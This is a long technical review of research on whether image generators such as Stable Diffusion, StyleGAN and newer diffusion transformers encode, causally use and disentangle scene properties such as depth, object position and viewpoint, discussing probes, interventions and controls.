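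Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used real photographs with existing annotations instead of generated pictures with estimated labels. They added noise to the photographs, ran Stable Diffusion on them and averaged the activations over marked regions. For each property, they then trained a linear classifier on 400 photographs to answer yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions. For depth, the classifier predicted whether region A was farther away on average than region B, and the correct answers came from a dataset that records the depth of every pixel.

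The classifier did well on depth, on whether two surfaces lie in the same plane or at right angles, on whether one object supports another, and on matching shadows to objects. The shadow question is useful because both the right and the wrong answer are shadows, so the classifier has to tell which object cast each one. Closeness in the picture must often help, though. The classifier did worse on materials and on recognising two visible pieces of a half-hidden object as parts of the same thing. The second weakness matters because a scene model should represent a sofa behind a monitor as one sofa.

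### Depth maps from StyleGAN

The activations of StyleGAN, a different kind of generator, support the same conclusion. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from photographs. It turns a list of numbers, its latent code w, into a picture in a single pass, without a prompt.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a way to make a StyleGAN that produces bedrooms draw depth maps without changing any of its weights. If G is the generator, they add a fixed list of numbers d to the latent code:

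G(w) = a picture of a bedroom

G(w + d) = a depth map of the same bedroom

The same d works for every bedroom the model generates. Other offsets produce surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (a surface's own colour, without the effect of light) and shading (the light that falls on it). To find an offset, the researchers used an existing estimator to produce the desired map for about 2,000 generated bedrooms, then searched for the d whose output best matched those maps. Around 200 pictures were often enough.

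StyleGAN's depth maps had an average error of 0.102 when measured against ZoeDepth's estimates, while Omnidata-v2, a network built to estimate depth, had an error of 0.124. This comparison favors StyleGAN because the search had fitted d to ZoeDepth's output. StyleGAN's normals were clearly worse than those of specialist networks, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.050.

Two other results are harder to explain as copying from the estimators. Bhattad and colleagues searched for albedo and shading separately, but the product of the two maps reproduced the image better than the product of the maps from the model used to guide the search. They also changed the lighting in the same rooms, which doesn't change the direction a surface faces. The specialist networks' normals still shifted by 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's changed much less. An offset that only imitated those networks should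 have been similarly sensitive to lighting.

As a control, Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset that would make StyleGAN swap the left and right halves of a picture, and found none, so offsets cannot make StyleGAN perform every image transformation. But this control is rather easy to pass, because a swap moves everything across the picture, while a depth map keeps everything in place. A stricter control would look for an offset that produces a map that lines up with the picture but describes nothing about the scene.

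The method also fails on real photographs. Researchers first have to find the latent code that reproduces a photograph, but the offsets don't work reliably on the codes that available techniques find. Bhattad and colleagues therefore had no measured depth to compare with StyleGAN's maps.

### How much a trained adapter adds

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, looked for the same four properties in several types of generator, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable detour beside them. If a layer multiplies its activations a by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

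o = W·a + U·(L·a)

L reduces the activations to a few numbers, eight in most of these experiments, and U expands them again. In Stable Diffusion, the adapters add 1.59 million parameters to the model's 943 million, or 0.17%. With the adapters, the model turns a photograph into a depth map in one pass, using the decoder that normally produces its pictures.

On real photographs with measured depth, the depth maps from Stable Diffusion had an error of 0.205, lower than ZoeDepth's 0.269. Its surface normal maps were off by 20.3 degrees on average, slightly more than Omnidata-v2's 18.9. The method also recovered scene properties from StyleGAN models of faces and bedrooms. It worked on VQGAN too, which Du and colleagues classify as autoregressive, though the depth and normals were rough.

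The method failed on StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, which has photographs of many different subjects. The normals and depth maps showed only basic shapes, and albedo and shading failed entirely. Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the poor quality of the model's images. The architecture was probably not the cause, since the same architecture trained on faces gave the best face normals in the study.

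To check that the adapters weren't producing the results on their own, the researchers trained them in the same way on a Stable Diffusion network with random weights. The results were poor, so the adapters depend on something the generator learned, though not necessarily depth. Training on pictures might only have produced useful features, such as detectors for edges and textures, from which an adapter could build a depth estimator. A random network would lack those features too.

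The number of labelled examples gives a better clue. Du and colleagues compared adapters with linear probes and with retraining the whole model. The table shows the average error in surface normals, in degrees:

| Labelled pictures | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Adapter | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Full retraining | 34.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |

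With 250 examples, the adapter beats the linear probe by only 1.4 degrees. By 4,000 examples, the probe has hardly improved, while the adapter has improved by another 7 degrees. Du and colleagues attribute the adapter's advantage to the information being spread through the network, since a linear probe uses only one layer at a time. This may be right, because more examples would help an adapter locate scattered information. But the adapter would improve in the same way if it were learning to compute normals from weaker cues.

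A control task could help to separate the two explanations. Researchers could train the same adapter to produce a map that is unrelated to the scene but about as hard to compute as depth, and count how many examples it needs. If it needed as few as it does for depth, the ease of learning depth would not be evidence that the generator has any special knowledge of it. Until someone runs this test, the linear probe is the better measure of what the network already has in readable form, because the adapter's results show what the network can do after a little more training.

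The more that further training changes a generator, the less the result reveals about what its activations originally contained. *EagleDepth* (2026) describes a depth estimator built on FLUX.2-klein, a recent open generator, with adapters that compress the activations to 256 numbers instead of eight. This is evidence that FLUX.2-klein is a good starting point for a depth estimator, but only weak evidence about what the activations contained before training. The same caution applies to Gabeur and colleagues' further training of Nano Banana Pro.

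### Newer generators

Chen and colleagues' result comes from a 2022 U-Net, but most newer systems use diffusion transformers. In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) read depth from the activations of FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer, without altering the model. They ran the model on real photographs at four noise levels and combined the activations. The predicted depths were off by about 12% on average. When they used only the activations from the nearly noise-free stage, the error was 43%.

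This fits the finding that depth appears early in denoising. It doesn't prove that several noise levels are necessary, because the comparison used only the final stage, and one well-chosen earlier stage might have done nearly as well. A larger problem is that the reader's trainable parts have about 36 million parameters and can combine information from across the picture, so some of the depth estimation may happen there. Under the decodability criterion, the result is encouraging but much weaker than one from a linear probe.

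In *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on the video generator Wan 2.1. Predictions of depth and normals were nearly as good as they would get between the 5th and 15th of 50 steps, while predictions of the final colours kept improving to the end. As in Stable Diffusion, geometry became readable before appearance. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) reports a depth error of 0.32 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, against 0.53 for DINOv2, a non-generative network trained on still images. With a smaller probe, both errors rose, but Wan's was still lower (0.37 against 0.62). These results don't show what a generator can learn from still pictures, because Wan learned from video, in which nearby things move across the frame faster than distant ones when the camera moves.

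The most careful test of newer still-image generators, in Ding's *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), concerns viewpoint. Ding rendered a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor from many camera positions, adjusting the camera each time so that the centres of the spheres fell on the same pixels. Linear probes then had to predict the viewing direction from the activations at the two spheres. This design avoids most of the earlier problems, because the rendering program placed the camera, which makes the labels exact, and the probes cannot use object category or position in the picture, which never change.

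On new scenes, with cameras in roughly the same places as during fitting, the probes were off by 4.5 degrees for the diffusion transformer PixArt-α, 6.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 2.1 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average. The same kind of probe on the models' inputs was off by 29 to 40 degrees, so the networks had made the direction much easier to read.

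Ding also trained a small network on nothing but measurements of the picture, such as the size of each sphere and the shape of its shadow. It was off by only 2.4 degrees, which is as good as the probes. If the experiment had stopped there, the probes might have been reading those same measurements. Ding then moved the cameras to places far from any used for fitting. The measurement network's error jumped to 63 degrees, while the probes on PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed below 8. Stable Diffusion 3 did less well, at 22. (The generators may have seen similar viewpoints in training. Only the probes had not.)

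The success did not extend to realistic objects. When scanned household items replaced the spheres, the diffusion transformers' probes were wrong by more than 90 degrees at the unfamiliar camera positions. The errors were smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the newer architecture did not encode viewpoint in a more general way. Ding warns that even for the spheres, visual cues that change in the same way in every scene could produce the same pattern without the network representing an angle.

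None of these studies repeats Chen and colleagues' depth test, which used a linear probe and a randomised network, on a current still-image generator. The finding probably holds for these generators too, since many different methods agree, but there is less direct evidence than one might expect from the number of papers.

### How far generators meet the criterion

Networks that only analyse images also encode depth. Zhan and colleagues found that DINOv2 does so about as well as Stable Diffusion, and *DINOv3* (2025) describes a depth estimator built on DINOv2's successor without changing that model's weights. Being able to decode a property such as depth from a generator's activations is therefore not enough to identify a world model.

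Stable Diffusion meets the criterion for coarse depth and, early in denoising, for the position of the main object. The results on real photographs make it unlikely that this is just an artefact of MiDaS. For newer diffusion transformers, the case is strong for viewpoint in very simple scenes and plausible for depth. The case is weak for materials and partly hidden objects, at least in the older Stable Diffusion, where Zhan and colleagues tested them. These findings are enough to reject the idea that generators contain nothing but unorganised facts about pixels. They don't rule out an idle depth channel, in which a perfectly readable depth map has no effect on the picture.

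## Does the model use the scene information it carries?

Stable Diffusion uses information about the position of the main object, and probably about the rough arrangement of near and far regions. When researchers changed the activations that a probe uses to predict these properties, the picture changed roughly as they intended. The evidence is weaker for distance itself and for newer generators, partly because the experiments lack some fairly simple controls.

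### What counts as use

A generator uses a scene property it carries if changing that property in the activations changes the picture as the same change in the scene would. If researchers change a car's encoded depth from 4 metres to 8, the new picture should show the same street with the car farther away.

The picture has to change in the right way. Overwriting a whole layer with random numbers might alter the car's distance along with everything else, which would show only that the layer affects the picture somehow.

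The property doesn't have to determine the whole picture, and the model may use it only partly. If some layers still carry the car's old position, the new picture may show the car somewhere between the old position and the new one.

### Moving objects inside Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested for use by turning their probes around. Instead of predicting a property from the activations, they chose a new value for the property and searched for activations from which the probe would predict it. For the main object, the experiment had five steps:

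1. They took one of their 371 test pictures, with its prompt and starting noise, and the outline that TRACER had drawn around the main object.
2. They moved this outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in random directions. That is about a fifth of the picture's width each way.
3. They restarted the generation from the same prompt and noise, paused it at a self-attention layer, and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the moved outline.
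4. They let the network continue from the adjusted activations, and made the same adjustment at the other chosen layers and denoising steps.
5. They ran TRACER on the finished picture and measured how well the new object overlapped the moved outline.

The prompt, noise and weights stayed the same, so any difference in the new picture came from the adjusted activations.

The adjustment in the third step uses the gradient of the probe's error. If a is the list of activations, p the probe, d′ the moved outline and L the error, the gradient is

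g = ∂L(p(a), d′)/∂a

It gives the direction in which the activations would have to change to increase the error fastest, so the program moves them the opposite way. Take a probe with two activations that predicts 2·a1 + a2. If both activations are 1, it predicts 3. If the target is 8 and L is the squared error, gradient descent increases a1 twice as fast as a2 until they reach 3 and 2, which gives 2·3 + 2 = 8. The activations with the largest probe weights therefore change the most. (Chen and colleagues used an optimiser called Adam, which rescales the step for each activation, so the real changes are less tidy.)

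They edited the object's position in the first five of the 15 denoising steps, and only in the nine self-attention layers in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid again. Edits in later steps could not effectively move the object. For depth, they shifted the whole MiDaS depth map in the same way, filled the gap with values from its edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers in the first three steps. Editing more steps did not improve either result. With five random shifts per picture, there were about 1,855 interventions of each kind. The table gives the medians:

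| What was moved | Measure | Original picture against the target | New picture against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the main object | Overlap (1 is perfect) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth map | Error (0 is perfect) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The original picture already overlaps the target by 0.46 because a large object still covers much of the same area after a 100-pixel shift.

The depth error of 0.63 is better than it may look, because the probe itself had an average error of 0.53 when it predicted the depth of ordinary pictures at the fifth step. Even if the generator had followed the adjusted activations perfectly, the new picture would probably have missed the target by a similar amount.

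Shifting a depth map changes where things appear in the picture, but not how far away they are. A bumper 4 metres away might appear 100 pixels further left, but it is still 4 metres away. The main depth experiment therefore shows that the generator uses information about where near and far regions belong in the picture. It doesn't show what happens when a single object moves away from the camera.

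A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to this. Chen and colleagues copied the depth values of the main object to another place in the depth map, then made the copy more and more distant. In the new pictures, a second object appeared there and moved further back each time. Its smaller size was part of the instruction, because they had shrunk the copy in the depth map to respect perspective. But in some examples the distant object also became blurred, as it would in a photograph focused on the foreground, and the depth map contained no information about focus. This is the kind of evidence we would expect from a scene model, because the generator added a consequence that nobody had specified. There are only a few examples, though, because the researchers had to prepare each depth map by hand. Blur and distance also go together in many photographs, so a learned association between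 the two would give the same result.

### What else could explain the result

Chen and colleagues compared the new pictures only with the originals, not with pictures made after an equally large change to the activations in an unrelated direction. That control matters less for the object's position, because the shifts were random and an unrelated change would be unlikely to move the object to the chosen place.

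The missing control is a bigger problem for depth, because the original picture is an easy baseline to beat. Even the probe on the network with random weights had a lower error (0.95) than a correct map in the wrong place (1.02), so a generic depth map can score better than a detailed one that has been shifted. If the intervention had only made each picture more generic, the error might still have fallen a little. It probably would not have fallen to 0.63, but only a control with unrelated changes could show how much of the improvement is due to depth.

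The intervention also doesn't rule out that the probe reads object categories, such as floor and sky, instead of distances. If it does, shifting the depth map would shift these categories across the picture, and the new picture would have the right depth map even if the network represented no distances. The experiment with the copied object is harder to explain this way, because the object's category stayed the same while its depth changed.

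Finally, MiDaS provided the labels for training the depth probe, the targets for the interventions and the scores for the results. Suppose MiDaS tended to estimate dark regions as nearer than they are. The probe would then learn to detect darkness, the intervention would darken the target region, and the MiDaS score would wrongly indicate success. TRACER had the same three roles in the other experiment. Such an error could inflate the averages, though it can't explain the published examples in which an object has plainly moved, such as a series in which a motorbike moves across the picture. Scoring the new pictures with a different estimator would be an easy check.

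### Placing objects with sparse features

Interventions of this kind predate text-to-image diffusion models. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues searched GANs for units (single channels of activations) that were active wherever one kind of object, such as a tree, appeared. They switched these units off to remove the objects from a picture, or on to add them. However, a large network seems to represent many more things than it has units, so a single unit often has no clear meaning.

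More recent work gets around this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a list of activations as the sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. The entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than single units. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained them on the version of Stable Diffusion that Chen and colleagues had studied. Each grid cell had 1,280 activations, and the dictionary had 5,120 features, of which only 10 or 20 could be active in a cell at once. To label the features, they generated 40,000 pictures and used existing vision models to find the objects in them. They labelled a feature "dog", for instance, if the region where it was active matched the dog's closely enough.

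They then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If f is the sum of the features with the label "dog" and β is the strength of the intervention, the activations a of each cell become

a + β·f inside the chosen quarter

a − f everywhere else

This combines insertion with removal, and Chen and colleagues did not test the two separately. Tinaz and colleagues used ten kinds of objects and all four quarters of the picture, and another network located the object's centre in the finished picture. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

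| When the intervention took place | Object in the intended quarter |
|---|---|
| Early (first 40% of denoising) | 80% |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% |
| Final (last 20%) | 23% |

This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that edits to an object's position work only in the early steps. In one failed edit in the middle stage, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book. By then the features still affected what was in a region, but no longer where the main objects were.

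The three stages are not quite comparable, though, because the edit's strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The paper attributes the large early value to information that bypasses the edit. The edit changed only the narrowest part of the U-Net, and the skip connections carry detail around it. The generator also runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions to follow the prompt more closely. The edit used features from the run with the prompt, and the other run may have preserved the old layout.

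*When Geometry Aligns* (Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish, 2026) analyses a related problem. If researchers mirror the activations in one branch of a U-Net but not in the branch that joins it, the next layer combines features from different places in the picture. Moving an object in only one branch should cause a similar mismatch. That mismatch may be one reason Chen and colleagues' depth interventions worked better when they edited all the self-attention layers.

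The 80% success rate is good evidence that the generator uses these features to determine what goes where. But the features represent kinds of objects, and the quarters are regions of a flat picture. An internal collage, which records only what kind of object goes in each part of the picture, would pass this test without representing depth. Tinaz and colleagues also did not measure whether a relocated dog was the right size for its new position or had a shadow on the ground beneath it.

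In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. From the five features that changed most, they could identify the step in 60% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that the prompt affects the features, but not that the features affect the picture. Yeung and colleagues say that the features' causal role remains open.

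### Activations the model would never produce

Both kinds of intervention can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues' optimiser looks for any activations that satisfy the probe, however unusual, and a strength of 4,000 may also take activations far outside their normal range. When such an edit works, it shows how the later layers respond to unusual activations, which may differ from how they handle ordinary ones. When it fails, the network may still use the information, but in a form that the edit damaged.

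*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers gave a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven possible answers lay around a loop, in the order of the week. The usual method of changing the answer from Tuesday to Friday moves the activations in a straight line across the inside of the loop, where normal activations are rare. This made the model's answers jump between days that are not neighbours. Moving the activations along the loop instead made the answers pass smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. Over four tasks of this kind, the straight path took the model's outputs, on average, about 2.8 times as far from its normal ones as the curved path did.

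They found the same pattern in a small network that predicts the next frame of a video game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They fitted a curve through the average activations for each position of the car. Moving the activations along this curve produced frames in which the car climbed smoothly. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the car blurred or its position seemed uncertain, and then it jumped to its destination.

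Wurgaft and colleagues did not test an image generator, but their method should also work on one. Researchers could collect a generator's activations for cars at 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres, fit a curve through the average activations at each distance, and move a car's activations along it. If this changed the car's distance more cleanly than moving the activations in a straight line along the probe's weights, the generator would probably be using a representation of distance that it also has in normal operation.

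Chen and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they stopped editing after three or five steps and the network completed the remaining steps on its own. Their published examples are coherent pictures with the object in its new place, which would be surprising if the later layers could not use the edited activations.

### Evidence from newer generators

Interventions also work in diffusion transformers, but the best-documented ones change object appearance, not scene layout. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with three transformer-based generators, two of which produce a picture in a single step. In one example, they generated a picture of a table, then kept the prompt and noise the same and added a feature matching the description "wooden table" only to the cells that the table covered. They repeated this kind of edit in 1,000 cases involving colours, materials,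 textures and local shapes.

They measured success with a network that scores how well a region of a picture matches a text. They compared each edit with a reference edit that used the full difference in activations between the original picture and one made from the desired description. With the best dictionaries, editing a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the reference edit's improvement, depending on the generator. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several strengths in each case and reported the most successful. The main comparison also lacks a control edit of the same strength in a random direction.

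Xu and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the picture changed, which the Stable Diffusion studies did not. Edits that matched the description better did not always preserve the surroundings better. In one case, doubling the strength of the edit did not improve the target region any further but nearly doubled the change outside it. A similar measurement for depth would show whether moving a car farther away also changes the houses next to it.

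In *StitchEdit*, Guo and Xu (2026) studied depth more directly, though they retrained the model instead of editing its activations. They started with Qwen-Image-Edit, an open 60-layer model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and trained an adapter that made it draw depth maps. For each layer, they then calculated which weight changes would improve the depth maps and which would improve the edits. The two sets of changes had almost the same direction in the first 20 layers, then gradually diverged, and were opposed from layer 45 onwards.

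Guo and Xu used this pattern to decide how much to train each layer for spatial edits, such as moving an object or changing the viewpoint. The depth maps of the resulting pictures correlated at 0.92 with the target depth maps, compared with 0.71 for the original Qwen-Image-Edit. When they assigned the amount of training to layers at random, the correlation was 0.83, so the pattern across layers seems to matter. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers' own depth model produced the target maps. The results suggest that depth and spatial editing can share computation in the early layers. But the adapter had already changed the model before the comparison, so they provide little evidence about whether the original model uses depth when it makes a picture.

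### Removing depth instead of moving it

Some of the best controls come from a study of a network that doesn't generate pictures at all. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, examined a vision transformer, a network that divides a photograph into patches, which its developers had trained only to classify photographs. A linear probe could predict the depth of each patch in photographs of rooms. Sanghavi then removed the information that the probe relied on. If h is the list of 768 activations for a patch and w is the list of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

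h′ = h − (h·w)w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. As a control, Sanghavi did the same with ten random directions. The table shows the probe's average error in metres:

| Layer | Before | Depth direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
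| 8 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.99 |

Removing a random direction made almost no difference except at layer 0, where the error rose by about 9%. Sanghavi also removed the depth direction at layer 8, a tenth at a time. The error rose smoothly, as one would expect if the direction contributed to the prediction in proportion to its size.

In another test, Sanghavi took pairs of photographs with very different depths and replaced only the depth component of one photo's activations with the other's. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at the next layer and 18% at the last. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. The network apparently recalculates depth from its other activations in later layers. If a generator did the same, removing depth from one layer might have little effect on the picture even if the generator relied heavily on depth.

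As Sanghavi acknowledges, the study is limited because removing the direction that a probe reads is bound to harm the probe. To show that the network uses depth, one would have to measure whether it classifies photographs less accurately after the removal. This kind of test is easier with an image generator, because anyone can inspect the picture it produces.

The random directions are also a fairly weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for, on average, 1/768 of the squared length of h. The depth direction may account for far more, so removing it may change h much more. A fairer control would remove an equally large component of h that encodes another property, such as colour.

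### What a stronger result would need

For image generators, a convincing test would combine these controls with measurements of the generated picture. Editing the model's representation of a car's depth should change the car's distance more than an equally large edit in an unrelated direction does, and should leave the car's colour and the houses behind it unchanged. Larger edits should also have larger effects, so that setting the depth to 5, 6 and 8 metres produces cars at increasing distances.

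Erasing depth information is a separate test from inserting it, because a generator might respond to inserted depth values that it normally ignores. If a generator relies on depth, then after the erasure its street scenes should still have plausible asphalt and brick, but more errors in perspective and in which objects cover others. Given Sanghavi's results, researchers would probably have to erase the information at every layer, and in Stable Diffusion also in the run without the prompt. If the pictures stayed the same, either the generator was not using the erased information or it had a second copy in a form that the probe missed.

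The most informative results would be consequences that the edit did not specify. Suppose a car is 200 pixels wide at 4 metres, and an edit moves it to 8 metres. It should now be about 100 pixels wide, a lamp post 6 metres away should stand in front of it, and its shadow should have moved back with it. Chen and colleagues' large experiments could not test for such effects, because they shifted the whole outline or depth map and scored only how well the output matched it.

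This test is hard to design. If researchers change the car's depth values but keep the region it covers the same size, they are asking for something 200 pixels wide at 8 metres, and a truck twice as wide as the car would be a correct answer. To avoid this, they would have to change the distance without fixing the outline, or use objects whose real size hardly varies. Occlusion is easier to test. If changing only the relative depth of the car and the lamp post reverses which one covers the other, that is hard to explain as a shift of familiar patches across the picture.

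### How much of the scene is in use

Stable Diffusion meets the criterion of causally used state for the position of the main object. Two groups, using different methods, moved objects to places they had chosen. Stable Diffusion probably also meets the criterion for the layout of near and far regions, although the effect may come partly from categories such as floor and sky. These results are enough to reject the idle channel as a description of Stable Diffusion, because changing what the probes read changes the picture.

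The evidence that Stable Diffusion uses the distance of individual objects consists of a few examples. In diffusion transformers, interventions by Xu and colleagues show that single features can control colour and material. It is plausible that these models also use depth and layout, but the experiments described here have largely not tested this.

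## Does the model compress images into separate generative factors?

The third criterion requires a generator to represent a scene in a form far shorter than the picture, with factors such as a car's position kept separate from everything else. An edit that moves a car in a generated picture doesn't show that the generator represents its position separately. Generators certainly compress images, and they separate some factors fairly well, especially pose and camera position. But many other directions in their latent codes and activations combine things that merely tend to appear together in photographs.

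### Why factors take less space than cases

Suppose pictures of a street vary in ten factors, such as the car's colour, its distance and the height of the sun, and each factor has ten possible values. There are then 10^10, or ten billion, possible pictures. A model could store all of them in a table, or it could store the 100 factor values and a renderer that turns one value for each factor into a picture.

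The description length of a collection of pictures is the number of bits it takes to write down a model and then to identify each picture for someone who has that model:

total length = length of the model + length of the pictures given the model

Picking one picture out of ten billion takes log2(10^10), or about 33 bits, with either the table or the renderer, so the whole saving comes from the size of the model. An uncompressed picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes about 3.1 megabytes, so a table of all ten billion would take about 31 million gigabytes. Even a 10-gigabyte renderer would be about three million times smaller.

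Storing images as separate factors doesn't always take less space than storing them in a table. A table of 1,000 of these pictures would take 3.1 gigabytes, less than the renderer, and the two would be the same size at about 3,200 pictures. A training set of billions of photographs is far beyond that point for anything that varies throughout the set, such as the direction of the light.

Real generators are too small to store a lookup table of images. Stable Diffusion's 943 million parameters take up 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough space for about 2,400 uncompressed pictures of the size it produces. But the imagined program that stitches streets together from copied squares also compresses images, so being small is not enough to meet the criterion.

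Short descriptions also exploit correlations. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits are old, and half of the old people but only a tenth of the young ones wear glasses. Recording whether someone wears glasses takes 0.73 bits on average if their age is already recorded, and 0.88 bits otherwise. An efficient model should therefore include the link between age and glasses. It could store how often the two occur together and keep a separate rule for drawing glasses, or it could merge age and glasses into a single "old with glasses" factor. Both models might produce equally realistic portraits, but only the first could reliably add glasses to a young face.

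### What counts as separate

A representation is disentangled if each generative factor can change without changing the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Five of the six measures they compared tended to correlate with each other, though only mildly on some datasets.

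*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) uses three related scores. Disentanglement is high if each number in the representation captures at most one attribute. Completeness is high if at most one number controls each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can predict the attributes from the representation.

These scores can come apart. Imagine a representation of a face that consists of two numbers:

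a = age + glasses

b = age − glasses

A code that stores a = age + glasses and b = age − glasses is perfectly informative, since a linear probe can recover age as (a + b)/2 and glasses as (a − b)/2. But its disentanglement and completeness are poor, because each number mixes both attributes. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b still changes glasses by 1 without changing age. Such a combination of changes is called a direction. Most studies of large generators look for directions that change only one attribute, because single activations usually mix several.

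Measuring whether factors are separate requires labels for them. Locatello and colleagues could use artificial pictures with known factors, while studies of photographic generators usually rely on classifiers that score attributes such as age. If editing one attribute changes another's score, that counts as entanglement only if the same change in the real world wouldn't have that effect. A smile should change the cheeks and eyes, and a lower sun should lengthen shadows.

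### Directions in GANs

GANs are convenient for this research because the picture depends largely on one list of numbers, the latent code. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score their attributes. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction n for the attribute points straight across this boundary and has length 1. An edit adds an amount α of it to a face's code z:

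z′ = z + α·n

The boundary for glasses correctly classified 95.6% of the held-back extreme faces and 80.1% of the 480,000 less clear-cut ones. Moving codes across the boundary added or removed glasses, but often changed other attributes too. The table compares the cosine between pairs of directions (0 means at right angles) with the correlation between the same attributes in the generated faces.

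| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Pose and glasses | −0.04 | 0.00 |

A move of 3 units along the glasses direction is therefore also a move of 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 units along the age direction. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtracted the shared part. If n1 is the direction for glasses and n2 the one for age, the corrected direction is

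n1′ = n1 − (n1·n2)·n2

Moving three units in this direction changes age by 3 × (0.38 − 0.38) = 0 and glasses by 3 × (1 − 0.38²) = 2.57. In the published examples, people gain glasses without growing visibly older.

The overlap between the directions does not prove that the GAN confuses age with glasses. The codes come from a random distribution that is the same in every direction, so if attributes depend on the code linearly, as Shen and colleagues assume, two attributes can be correlated in the pictures only if their directions overlap. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found nearly the same correlations in the training photographs, so the GAN had to learn this overlap to produce a realistic mix of faces. The success of the corrected edit is better evidence about whether the factors are separate, because it suggests that the network can draw glasses without drawing age.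 When Shen and colleagues rescored 2,000 faces edited without the correction, they found that adding glasses raised the age score considerably, but making faces older barely changed the glasses score.

It is harder to argue that StyleGAN separates its factors. It converts z into a second code, w, where the directions for different attributes are almost all at right angles to each other. Yet moving w in the age direction still added glasses. Subtracting the part that the age direction shares with the glasses direction didn't help, because they shared almost nothing. So two directions can be almost at right angles even when moving along one also changes the other's attribute in the picture.

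Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions without a classifier. They sampled many w codes and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the codes vary most. Only the first 20 of the 512 components produced large changes in geometry and viewpoint. In a model that generates cats, they fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose but kept the appearance. Eight random directions produced no such division, so the result depends on which directions are chosen.

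They also studied BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects. One component zoomed in or out for every kind they tested. We would expect this if the model had a general factor for camera distance, or at least for the object's size in the picture. Other components were less like causes. One made pictures bluer, which could suggest winter for some kinds of objects and night for others.

*StyleSpace Analysis* examined the individual style values that control each channel of StyleGAN2. On the three scores combined, these values separated attributes better than either z or w. Some of the entanglement found in earlier studies may therefore come from the code they edited rather than from the generator as a whole.

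### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no obvious equivalent of the GAN's code. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the encoded prompt, the compressed image and the internal states at each denoising step, and concludes that it is unclear which should count as the latent space. One popular choice is h-space, the activations at the narrowest part of the U-Net, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*.

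At each denoising step, the models they studied use the predicted noise twice. They subtract it to estimate the clean picture, P, and then add a slightly smaller amount of it back, D, to obtain the input for the next step. Kwon and colleagues shifted the activations h only when calculating P:

next array = c·P(h + Δh) + D(h)

Here c is a fixed number for each step. The edit leaves D alone because the predicted noise has opposite signs in the two parts. In a step where the clean picture's share of the variance rises from 0.50 to 0.52, an edit that increases the predicted noise by 1 lowers the first part by 0.72 and raises the second by 0.69, so the two changes almost cancel. If the edit affects only the first part, the full change of 0.72 remains.

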